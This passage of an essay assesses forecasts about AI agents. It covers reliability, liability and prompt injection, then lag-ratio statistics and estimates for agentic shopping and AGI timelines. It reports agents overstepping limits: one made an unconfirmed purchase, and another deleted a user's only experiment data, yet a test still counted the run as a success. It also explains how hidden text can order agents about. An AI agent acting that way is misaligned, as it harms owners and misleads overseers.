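People can work with an agent that sometimes fails if they can tell when it is likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues call this predictability and single it out as one of the areas that most need improvement. When an agent reports 80% confidence, for example, it should succeed about 80% of the time. Its owner could then check only the doubtful jobs, which would make delegating much less work. Maes's mail agent depended on the same predictability.

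An agent's worst mistakes matter as well as its average ones. In 2025, a Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 without asking him to confirm. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The agent then finished its assigned task, so the test counted the run as a success.

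Hermans asked in 1996 how an owner could be sure that an agent would not "run up an outrageous bill". Lawmakers and courts have only partly settled that question. Under a model law that nearly every American state has adopted since 1999, programs can make a binding contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. An owner may therefore have to pay for a purchase that the agent misunderstood, unless the shop accepts a return or the agent's maker offers a refund. The August ruling helps companies like Perplexity, but under its reasoning the shopper is the one who enters the website. Amazon also pointed out in its notice to Muse users that customers had agreed to its conditions, so a shopper could conceivably be in breach of contract because of how an agent behaved.

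Better guarantees could solve much of this even if the agents didn't improve. In the 1990s many people were afraid to type a credit card number into a website. Fraud continued, but card companies promised to cover the losses, and online shopping kept growing. A company might likewise win over more customers by refunding its agent's mistakes than by halving their number.

Deliberate attacks are harder to guarantee against than chance errors. A language model receives both its owner's request and the contents of a web page as text, and it has no reliable way to tell instructions from information. Anyone who can write a product review, an email or a calendar invitation can therefore try to give the agent orders. If it obeys, it might buy the wrong product or send private information to a stranger. If it doesn't, the attacker can keep changing the wording until it does.

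The risk is greatest for an agent that can read private data, reads text from strangers, and can send messages or spend money. A good personal agent needs to do all three. It can't answer mail without reading what strangers have written, or book a trip without the owner's name and a way to pay.

Companies can restrict an agent to approved sites, limit how much it may spend, or make it ask before any important step. These precautions work to some extent, but each makes delegation less attractive. An owner who has to approve six steps of a booking may decide to make the booking without the agent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes a similar drawback of safeguards against an agent's own errors, since saving checkpoints and revising plans as the agent works can slow it down.

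### Who made the forecasts

Companies that sell agents benefit when people expect them soon. Market research firms benefit too, because a report on a market that is about to grow quickly is easier to sell than one on a market that will stay small. Ovum called its 1994 report "Intelligent agents: the new revolution in software", and Nwana and Ndumu thought it had "wildly speculated" about sales. Hermans noticed that researchers at the time mostly expected agents to appear gradually in everyday products, while large companies were convinced there would be a revolution.

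If these interests distorted the dates, academics should have done better. The two scored tables for 1989 to 2022 contain 26 forecasts with a lag ratio. Leaving out Kurzweil's five, which don't fit any of the groups, gives this comparison:

| Forecasters | Forecasts | On time or early | Median lag ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics, including Hermans | 9 | 2 | At least 3.7 |
| Market researchers and consultants | 9 | 0 | At least 2.5 |
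| Companies forecasting their own products | 3 | 2 | 1.0 |

The academics have the worst median, though this is partly because seven of the market researchers' nine ratios are lower limits that may still rise. Market researchers have the worst record for being on time, but the difference is easily due to luck. If the two successes had fallen at random among the 18 forecasts by academics and market researchers, the chance that both would belong to academics is:

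(9 ÷ 18) × (8 ÷ 17) ≈ 24%

The groups also forecast different things. All nine market researchers' forecasts were about adoption, while most of the academics' were about what agents would be able to do. Companies did well when they forecast a product launch a few months ahead, but AT&T's promise of shopping agents has a ratio of over 40. Five of the nine academic forecasts come from one student, who took some of his ideas from a market research panel. The sample is therefore too small and uneven to show whether commercial interests made forecasts worse.

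Academics had a stake too. Maes helped found a company that sold recommendations, and Hendler had run the government program that funded much of the early work on the Semantic Web. Researchers also need grants, which are hard to get for work that nobody expects to matter.

The best evidence that people's interests affect what they say is that General Magic was far more cautious in its prospectus, which could get it sued, than in its press announcements.

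### How ChatGPT spread so quickly

However, people sometimes adopt new software quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It had a million users within five days and, by one widely quoted estimate, 100 million two months later. A forecaster who expected a long delay between its launch and its common use would have been badly wrong.

Developers had been able to use the underlying technology since 2020 through GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, but most people had never heard of it. OpenAI then trained a newer model to hold a conversation and let people use it for free on a simple web page.

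ChatGPT also avoided nearly everything that was holding agents back. It didn't need a shop's permission or a credit card, and it couldn't buy anything by mistake. Delegating a question to it was cheap, too. Suppose looking something up takes three minutes, while asking ChatGPT takes half a minute and reading the answer takes another half. If one answer in ten is useless and costs five minutes, the user still gains a minute and a half:

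3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − (0.10 × 5) = 1.5

The failure rate is the same as in the three-minute errand example, where the user lost four minutes. But a bad answer, at least if the user notices the mistake, usually does much less harm than a bad booking.

Agents could reach a similar point suddenly, because gradual improvements can make many jobs worth delegating at about the same time. If the failure rate in the earlier example fell from 10% to 2% and checking took half a minute instead of two, delegating the ten-minute job would save 7.7 minutes and delegating the three-minute job would save 0.7. Something like this seems to have happened with coding agents at the end of 2025, when Karpathy went from writing most of his code by hand to delegating most of it within weeks.

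Shopping is less likely to change so abruptly. Better models will make fewer mistakes at the checkout, but Amazon can still block agents from its site.

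## How much to discount a current forecast

Readers can use the scored forecasts from 1989 to 2022 to estimate how many years to add to a new forecast about agents. The estimate differs between claims about what agents can do and claims about how many people will use them. It also depends on how one treats the forecasts that are still open.

### Pooling the lag ratios

The scored tables for those years contain 26 forecasts with a lag ratio, the years a forecast took divided by the years it allowed. Eleven are capability claims, like Maes's two years for a learning mail agent. The other 15 are adoption claims, if Negroponte's theater of agents counts as one. (It could replace the desktop only if people used it.)

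| | Capability claims | Adoption claims |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 11 | 15 |
| On time or early | 3 | 1 |
| Still open, or with only an earliest possible date | 1 | 11 |
| Median ratio, closed forecasts only | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Median ratio, open forecasts at their current minimum | 3.1 | At least 2.6 |
| Median ratio, survival method | 3.1 | More than 7.5 |

Among the forecasts that have closed, both kinds took a little over twice as long as promised. For adoption, that figure rests on only four of the 15 claims, and one of those is Hermans's forecast about human-like characters, which came true early because Microsoft added an animated paper clip assistant to Office. The figure leaves out the other 11 adoption claims because they have been too slow to close.

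Counting those 11 at their current minimum corrects this only in part. Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. Their usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, works for forecasts too. Each time a forecast comes true, one calculates what share of the forecasts that had lasted that long stayed open, and then multiplies the shares. Eight adoption claims had lasted to a ratio of 2.6, for example, and one came true at that point, so seven-eighths stayed open. For all four closings, the result is:

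14/15 × 12/13 × 7/8 × 3/4 ≈ 57%

By this estimate, 57% of the adoption claims would still be open after five times the forecast time. The last step of the estimate rests on only four forecasts, so the figure could easily be 40% or 75%. Still, a typical capability claim took about three times as long as forecast, while the typical adoption claim has stayed open so long that no one can estimate its delay yet.

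### Many failures, one missing ability

The 26 forecasts are weaker evidence than they appear because some of their errors share a cause. Six of the 14 closed forecasts came true between 2022 and 2025: AT&T's shopping agents, three of Hermans's forecasts and two of Kurzweil's. All six date from the 1990s and had deadlines from 1994 to 2019. They came true almost together because they all depended on software that understands ordinary language. If that software had arrived in 2012, all six errors would have been much smaller.

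Statisticians have a formula for how many independent cases a group of related ones is worth. If *n* cases all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the number is:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation among the 26 forecasts is 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as seven independent forecasts. At 0.3, they provide about as much as three. Nobody can measure the correlation, but it is unlikely to be close to zero.

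Of the 11 capability claims, six needed software that could handle ordinary language or match up different programs' terms, and their median ratio is at least 5. The other five have a median of 1.0. The comparison makes those five look better than they should, because knowing how late a forecast was can influence the judgment of what it depended on, and because three of the five concerned software that somebody was already making. Still, it suggests that a forecaster's main risk is relying on an ability that nobody has developed yet.

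Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, make a similar distinction between "grind" and "insight". Grind is a lot of familiar work, and people predict fairly well how long it will take. Video games, for example, often come out late but rarely absurdly late. Insight is a new idea, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when one will come.

Software can now understand language, so multiplying every new deadline by three would discount today's forecasts for an obstacle that no longer exists. But today's forecasts may share a new obstacle, because those about booking, scheduling and buying all depend on agents that rarely make mistakes. If such agents are another 15 years away, all of those forecasts will be wrong.

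### What larger studies found

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) is the best-known test of old technology forecasts. It examines 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed in their 1967 book, *The Year 2000*, as very likely before the end of the century. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, and about 45% of the forecasts had an average rating good enough to count as accurate. Pervasive business use of computers was among the best rated, and human hibernation was among the worst.

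Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this as their level of confidence, though he admits the book is ambiguous. His best evidence is the book's next list, of "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even bets, give or take a factor of five. That allows chances of up to 83%, so they must have thought the hundred items on the first list were more likely than that.

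The average combines fields with very different accuracy. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, while no other field did much better than half. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay similarly observed that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much in almost every field and too little in electronics. He also pointed out that automated grocery and department stores had become technically feasible, "but we don't want them". A forecast about shopping agents is partly about computers, where Kahn and Wiener were usually right, and partly about shopping habits.

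Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) examined nine attributes of forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical trends were the most accurate about timing, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Panels of experts were best at naming things that eventually happened. The forecasters of agents fit this pattern well, since most of the tasks they named are now possible but most of their dates were wrong.

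This research began as work for the US Defense Department. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that in 2012 the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to verify 1,055. One of its members later studied forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, verified 435 of them, from sources such as NASA, the United Nations and Kahn and Wiener's book. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the time allowed, which is the same as a lag ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. Here are her results beside the same test for the 26 agent forecasts:

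| Group | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mullins: forecasts from numerical trends | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Mullins: technology forecasts by any method | 47 of 128 | 37% |
| Mullins: forecasts from expert panels | 10 of 61 | 16% |
| Agents: capability claims | 5 of 11 | 45% |
| Agents: adoption claims | 0 of 15 | 0% |

The comparison is loose because many of the agent forecasts had deadlines of only a few years. Even so, forecasts of what agents would be able to do were about as accurate as technology forecasts in general, while forecasts of their adoption were unusually inaccurate.

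Two of Mullins's conclusions are weaker than they sound. She found that long-term forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late, but she could calculate timing errors only for the 236 events that had happened, which has the same effect as dropping open forecasts. She also found that events predicted by expert panels came six years sooner than expected on average, which makes the experts look cautious, but only 19 of the 58 forecasts in that calculation had come true.

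She also concluded that every method beat a random guess, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time, but expert panels did worse than that. Her test did not show that any method was worse than guessing, which is not evidence that every method was better.

Muehlhauser had commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how far to trust long forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), he writes that he could learn little from old forecasts because many were vague or impossible to check, and because forecasters rarely stated their confidence or had much incentive to be accurate. He was not convinced by the random-guess comparison either. Without a baseline, a high score may only mean that the questions were easy.

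Most of these objections apply to forecasts about agents. None of the 26 forecasts included a probability. If Maes gave her mail agent a 50% chance of becoming a product within two years, we can learn almost nothing about her judgment from her miss. Accuracy scores also depend on how strict the grader is. Kurzweil rated 78% of his forecasts for 2009 entirely correct, while the programmer Dan Luu, in a review of several futurists, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

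### Twenty to thirty years

Nielsen proposes a simpler rule. He thinks a new kind of interface takes 20 to 30 years to go from a working research demonstration to dominance, a delay he calls "vision lag". His examples are the mouse, the noncommand interfaces he described in 1993, and conversational interfaces, which researchers built throughout the 1980s and which he thinks became real in 2023. By his own dates, conversational interfaces took more than 30 years.

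All three examples eventually succeeded, so the rule leaves out ideas that never did. It also doesn't fit very well with the tasks people wanted agents to do. Mail filters took about 12 years to get from demonstration to general use, and software that could search a user's own files for a lunch date took about 15. Scheduling, travel booking and buying by agents are still not in common use after 28 to 33 years.

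The choice of starting point is an even bigger problem. Under Nielsen's range of 20 to 30 years, shopping agents should have become dominant between 2016 and 2026 if we count from MIT's Kasbah marketplace in 1996, but between 2045 and 2055 if we count from OpenAI's Operator in 2025. Starting from the first demonstration of the method that eventually works seems more sensible, but then the lag can be much shorter. Half of American adults were using chatbots six years after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Nielsen's range is a useful warning about slow adoption, but it shouldn't be the only estimate.

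### Six steps

A reader can discount a new forecast as follows:

1. Split it into claims about capability and adoption, and settle what would count as success.
2. List what is still missing, and decide whether each missing part needs grind or insight.
3. Choose at least two reference classes, meaning sets of past cases to compare it with, before doing any arithmetic.
4. Estimate the chance that each missing part will be ready in time. Start from a reference class and adjust for current evidence.
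5. Multiply the chances, estimating each one as if the earlier parts were already in place.
6. Write down what would change the answer, and by how much.

Small reference classes need a correction. If none of six similar forecasts came true on time, the chance for the next one is low but not zero. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so 0 out of 6 becomes 1 out of 8, or 12.5%.

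The fifth step is easy to abuse, because a skeptic can make any forecast look hopeless by dividing it into enough missing parts. Ten parts with an 80% chance each give a total of only 11%. Two or three are usually enough. The parts also affect one another, so each chance has to be estimated as if the earlier parts were already in place. For example, shops would probably be more willing to admit agents that rarely made mistakes.

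### Gates's five years

Gates's forecast of November 2023 has about two years left. If it is read as a claim that agents will be able to do errands such as booking a trip, it still requires dependability and permission to use enough websites, both of which agents mostly lack.

Permission is the smaller problem for a trip, because an agent needs only one suitable airline and one suitable hotel to let it in. An 80% chance seems reasonable if agents are dependable by then. The chance that they will be dependable varies greatly with the reference class:

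| Reference class | Came true on time | Chance of dependability, by Laplace's rule | Chance for the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability claims, 1989–2022 | 3 of 11 | 31% | 25% |
| Those that had to wait for language understanding | 0 of 6 | 12% | 10% |
| Those that did not | 3 of 5 | 57% | 46% |
| All forecasts since 2023 with deadlines that have passed | 3.5 of 8, counting partial successes as half | 45% | 36% |

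The choice between the second and third rows depends on whether steady, incremental work is enough to make agents dependable. Coding agents are the best evidence that it is. They went from frustrating to useful at the end of 2025 without any widely recognized new idea, and the length of the software jobs agents can complete has grown at a fairly steady rate for years. But Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, and no one has a reliable way to stop agents from obeying instructions hidden in a web page.

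Grind looks slightly more likely. Giving the third row a weight of two-thirds and the second a weight of one-third produces 34%, close to the result for recent forecasts. Several new generations of models should appear in the remaining two years, which justifies raising the estimate to about 40%. Gates gave no probability, but a reader who took "in the next five years" as near certainty should cut that estimate by more than half.

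The same choice affects the date. At the median ratio of 3.1 for old capability claims, Gates's forecast would come true in 2039. Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was taking 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as its *AI 2027* scenario allowed. At that pace, Gates's forecast would come true between mid-2029 and late 2030.

If he meant that most people would stop choosing apps, the adoption claims are the right comparison. One of those 15 came true on time, which gives his forecast a 12% chance by Laplace's rule. That is probably too high, since the one success was Microsoft's paper clip assistant.

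If an independent tester has asked agents to arrange 100 ordinary trips by the end of 2027, and at least 95 have gone right without help, the estimate should rise to about 75%. If the best agents still need an owner to watch them at that point, it should fall to 15% or less.

### Fifteen percent of online shopping

EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) forecasts that "AI-driven commerce" in the United States will grow from under $50 billion in 2026 to nearly $300 billion in 2030, or from about 3% of online sales to 15%. Treating these as round numbers, the growth required is:

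(300 ÷ 50)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 57% a year

That is about half the growth rate that OC&C predicted for voice shopping. If the growth takes *r* times as long as EMARKETER expects, sales in 2030 will be:

50 × 6^(1/r) billion dollars

The table uses four values of *r* from the record:

| Comparison | Lag ratio | Sales in 2030 | Year sales reach $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast as it stands | 1 | $300 billion | 2030 |
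| *AI 2027*, at the slow end of its authors' estimate | 1.4 | $180 billion | About 2032 |
| Adoption claims, with open ones at their minimum | 2.6 | $100 billion | 2036 |
| Janca's panel on how many people would find agents helpful | 5 | $72 billion | 2046 |

An error as large as OC&C's would be worse than any of these, because it would reduce $300 billion to an eighth of that, or $37.5 billion, which is less than EMARKETER's figure for 2026.

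A range of $100 billion to $180 billion is a sensible central estimate, because chatbots have spread much faster than the agents of the 1990s but shopping agents still depend on the shops' cooperation. The chance of reaching the full $300 billion is perhaps one in four. That is roughly halfway between the 12% success rate of old adoption claims and the 45% rate of forecasts since 2023, lowered slightly because most of the recent forecasts were about capability.

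Other firms' forecasts for 2030 look similar. Morgan Stanley's *Here Come the Shopping Bots* forecasts that agents will account for 10% of online retail, or about twice that if things go well, and Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) puts the share at 15% to 25%. Their agreement adds little confidence, since analysts read one another's work and use much the same evidence about how people shop. If retailers keep agents out, all three forecasts will be wrong.

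The definition of an agent purchase matters even more than the reference class. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Bain counts purchases that agents "initiate, influence or complete", and people still directed most of their own purchases in late 2025. If agents completed one in ten of the sales in the central estimate, they would handle $10 billion to $18 billion in 2030, less than 1% of online sales.

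The forecasts of the 1990s had complete delegation in mind, so it is worth estimating the chance that agents will choose and pay for 15% of online purchases by 2030. Three things are missing. The chance of dependable checkout by 2029 might be 60%, since that allows a year more than Gates's deadline. If agents are dependable, the chance that the largest shops admit them might be 50%. If both happen, the chance that enough customers hand over the payment might be 30%:

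0.60 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 9%

Each number is a judgment, and the last is the least certain, because only about one consumer in ten trusts an agent to buy without approval. Mousicos (2026) suggests in *Agentic AI* that consumers do want agents to make purchases, as shown by the success of Meta's Muse, but that retailers may not want agents on their sites. If Amazon reaches an agreement with Meta or OpenAI, the 50% should rise to about 80% and the total to 14%.

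Sales in 2027 will provide an earlier test of the broad forecast. MediaPost's *AI Agents Forecast To Drive $100B In Sales By Next Year* (2026) gives a figure of $100 billion for that year, although it may not cover the same purchases as EMARKETER's. If EMARKETER's own count doubled to $100 billion in 2027, sales would be growing faster than its forecast requires. A count below $65 billion would suggest an outcome in the lower half of the table.

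### What carries over to AI timelines

On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. He uses the term to mean, roughly, an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built the "automated research intern" it had promised and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

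People have made forecasts like these since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities. Of the 62 they attributed to experts, 21 were for a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That range suits forecasters because it is near enough to make their work seem important but too far off for them to be proved wrong soon. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and they looked much like the rest.

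They also tested an idea partly inspired by Pattie Maes, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The idea did not hold up, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they misread a column in their spreadsheet as showing who was an expert, when it recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Ray Kurzweil and several others were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. Most of the clustering remained when Armstrong redid the analysis, with 36% of all predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead, and 54% of those from researchers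 working specifically on human-level AI.

Legg's forecast is an exception to this pattern of a date that keeps moving away. At the end of 2011, he gave 2028 as the mean of his estimates for human-level AI. That was about as far ahead as the typical failed prediction, but he has kept roughly the same date for 15 years, and it is now little more than a year away.

How far to discount his 65% depends, again, on the comparison. Kahn and Wiener's confidence of about 92.5% means odds of 12.3 to 1, but their forecasts came true at odds of about 0.8 to 1, so they overstated the odds by a factor of 15. For computers and communication, where 80% came true, the factor was only about 3. Legg's 65% means odds of 1.86 to 1, which gives:

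1.86 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.12, a chance of 11%

1.86 ÷ 3.1 = 0.60, a chance of 38%

AI forecasts made in 2022 are a reason to raise a current forecast rather than discount it. Experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave an average chance of only about 25% to four AI results that all happened. Someone who thought Legg was also underestimating AI progress would raise his 65%.

The case for a large discount is that the last missing part has repeatedly taken longer than forecasters expected, and that they often noticed it only after the others had been solved. Researchers in 1995 worried about message formats and ontologies, but once language models had dealt with those, dependability turned out to be a serious separate problem. Minimal AGI requires having no important gaps, so one persistent weakness could delay it for years even if everything else went well. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh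 (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also found that experts were generally overconfident, and recommended greater uncertainty about all predictions.

But most of the delay in personal agents came from obstacles to adoption, and very few of those exist inside an AI laboratory. OpenAI can run an automated researcher without getting Amazon's permission, persuading a quarter of the public to trust it, or deciding who pays for a wrong hotel booking. Its own staff would be the first users, and they can check much of the work by running experiments. Programmers had similar advantages, and they got useful agents years before travelers did.

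Forecasters also get better feedback than they used to. Armstrong and Sotala thought that predictions of AI were bound to be poor partly because nobody found out for decades whether they were right. Researchers now see new test results every few weeks, and they can break the problem into parts and measure each one. This should make short-term forecasts more accurate, although it helps less with judging what the tests leave out.

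For these reasons, the adoption ratios should not affect how we judge Legg's or OpenAI's dates. The capability ratios are relevant, but they rest on so few independent cases that they mainly justify a wider range. For Minimal AGI before 2028, a probability between a third and a half seems defensible. The computing forecasts in *The Year 2000* support the lower end, while recent forecasts that proved too cautious support a higher figure. That range is meaningfully lower than 65%, but it should not be treated as reassuring. A company might sensibly drop a plan for shopping agents if the expected market fell from $300 billion to $100 billion, but a government preparing for AI that can do most human thinking would need much the same preparations at 40% as at 65%.

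In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated researcher by March 2028, 29 months later. If the work takes 1.4 times as long as planned, the researcher will arrive around the beginning of 2029, and with the old capability ratio of 3.1 it will arrive in 2033. If OpenAI has been as overcautious as the 2022 experts were about the Mathematical Olympiad, with a ratio of 0.4, it should have arrived already. "Researcher" needs a definition before any of these dates can be scored. A reasonable test would be whether OpenAI's agents can choose a question, run the experiments and reach a conclusion that its staff accept without redoing the work. If the staff still have to redo most of the work by the middle of 2027, the March 2028 goal will look much less likely.
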